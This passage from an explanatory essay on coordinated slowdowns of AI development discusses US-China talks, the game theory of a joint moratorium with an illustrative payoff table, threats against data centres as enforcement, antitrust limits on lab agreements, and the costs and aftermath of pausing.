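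The United States and China announced their own talks that month, with a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They planned another exchange by November. An incident channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit what either side develops. President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

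By early December 2026, the visible slowing had come from companies acting alone, mainly from Anthropic's training delay in November. A delay like that could prompt rivals to slow down too, but only if they can tell it is real. Nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original start date, which rivals would need to confirm the delay.

### If China does not slow down

An agreement among American labs would not bind Chinese ones. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind, so a six-month American pause could use up nearly the whole lead if Chinese labs kept their current pace. They would probably slow down a little, because they would have less new American work to copy.

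The effect of a smaller gap on the danger is harder to predict. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that may deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. If the rivalry is only moderate, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state holds back unless it catches up. An American pause that let China catch up could therefore remove a reason for Chinese caution. This is a good argument against a long pause by one country, but a much weaker one against a pause by both.

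Supporters of a joint moratorium argue that two rival governments would each have a selfish interest in it, because a system that escaped control could ruin both countries. Suppose winning the race is worth $10 trillion to a state, losing costs it $5 trillion, and a catastrophe costs each state $30 trillion. If either state races, the risk of catastrophe is 30 percent. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. The table shows one state's expected gain or loss, in trillions of dollars.

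| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0 | −12.5 |
| State races | −2 | −7.25 |

With these invented numbers, a state does best to pause if it is sure its rival has paused, and to race if it expects its rival to race. Each therefore needs good evidence of what the other is doing, but neither would cheat if that evidence showed the other had paused.

If the risk is below 25 percent, it becomes profitable for one state to race while the other holds back. At 20 percent, a state would gain $2 trillion by breaking the moratorium, although both would still be better off keeping it than if both raced. An agreement would then need inspections and penalties. A government that thinks the danger is small has no selfish reason to stop, so much of the dispute about China is about how dangerous AI is.

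The penalty could also be the sabotage or destruction of data centres. Fudenberg and Koh cite two proposals, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang in 2025 and by the AI Futures Project in 2026, in which the United States and China use this threat to keep each other in check. The threat would have real force, but a false alarm could start a conflict that a slower race would have avoided.

### Cartels and antitrust law

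An agreement to slow down could also protect the companies that make it. Fudenberg and Koh cite two critics, the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, who warn that government intervention may mainly protect established firms and their profits. During a slowdown, customers wait longer for better models, and the lab with the best model can charge a premium for longer.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, though, the leader loses its whole lead under pacing, because it waits at the safety limit while its rival races to catch up. A real agreement with the same rule would help followers and new companies until they reached the frontier. Critics would be right to suspect an agreement that froze everyone's current position or let the largest labs decide who could train a powerful model, and the leader may prefer an agreement of that kind.

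American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree on prices or on how much they will sell. Gan notes that Department of Justice guidance applies a *rule of reason* to qualifying research ventures and standard-setting, which weighs their benefits against the harm to competition. Safety standards could qualify fairly easily. A joint limit on research is less certain to qualify, because it delays products that customers want. Gan cites the law firm Crowell & Moring, which says that even the Accord's regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

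Gan would distinguish limits on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption for research limits would be harmless. Under such an exemption, labs could agree on the size of their next training runs while still competing on the price of existing models. A limit set by law would avoid much of the problem, since companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a private deal. Companies could also respond to each other's restraint without any agreement, as they do in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

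### What waiting costs

Delaying a better model harms the people it would have helped. If a new model would save 10,000 lives a year by speeding up medical research, delaying it by six months would lead to 5,000 more deaths. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a disaster that would kill a million people by more than half a percentage point, but not if the labs learn nothing useful in those six months.

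Stopping development also doesn't make existing systems safe. *Racing to Ruin* briefly considers a danger that remains after companies stop. A company then has reason to stop only if further progress would make the danger much worse. If the danger is already high and would hardly rise, the company gains little safety by stopping, so it keeps going. Companies that wait until their systems are very dangerous may therefore find it harder to stop than companies that try earlier.

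Progress may also be faster after a pause than before it. In Gan's model, computing power keeps growing during a pause and a lab's capacity for research doubles every year, so a lab that paused for a year would restart at twice its previous speed. It would know more about safety by then, but governments and customers would have less time to react to each new AI system.

The companies would also need to agree on when to start again. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* assumes that both companies can see exactly when safety research has caught up. Real labs would have to judge this from tests that they interpret differently, and a lab that had fallen behind would have a reason to ask for more time.
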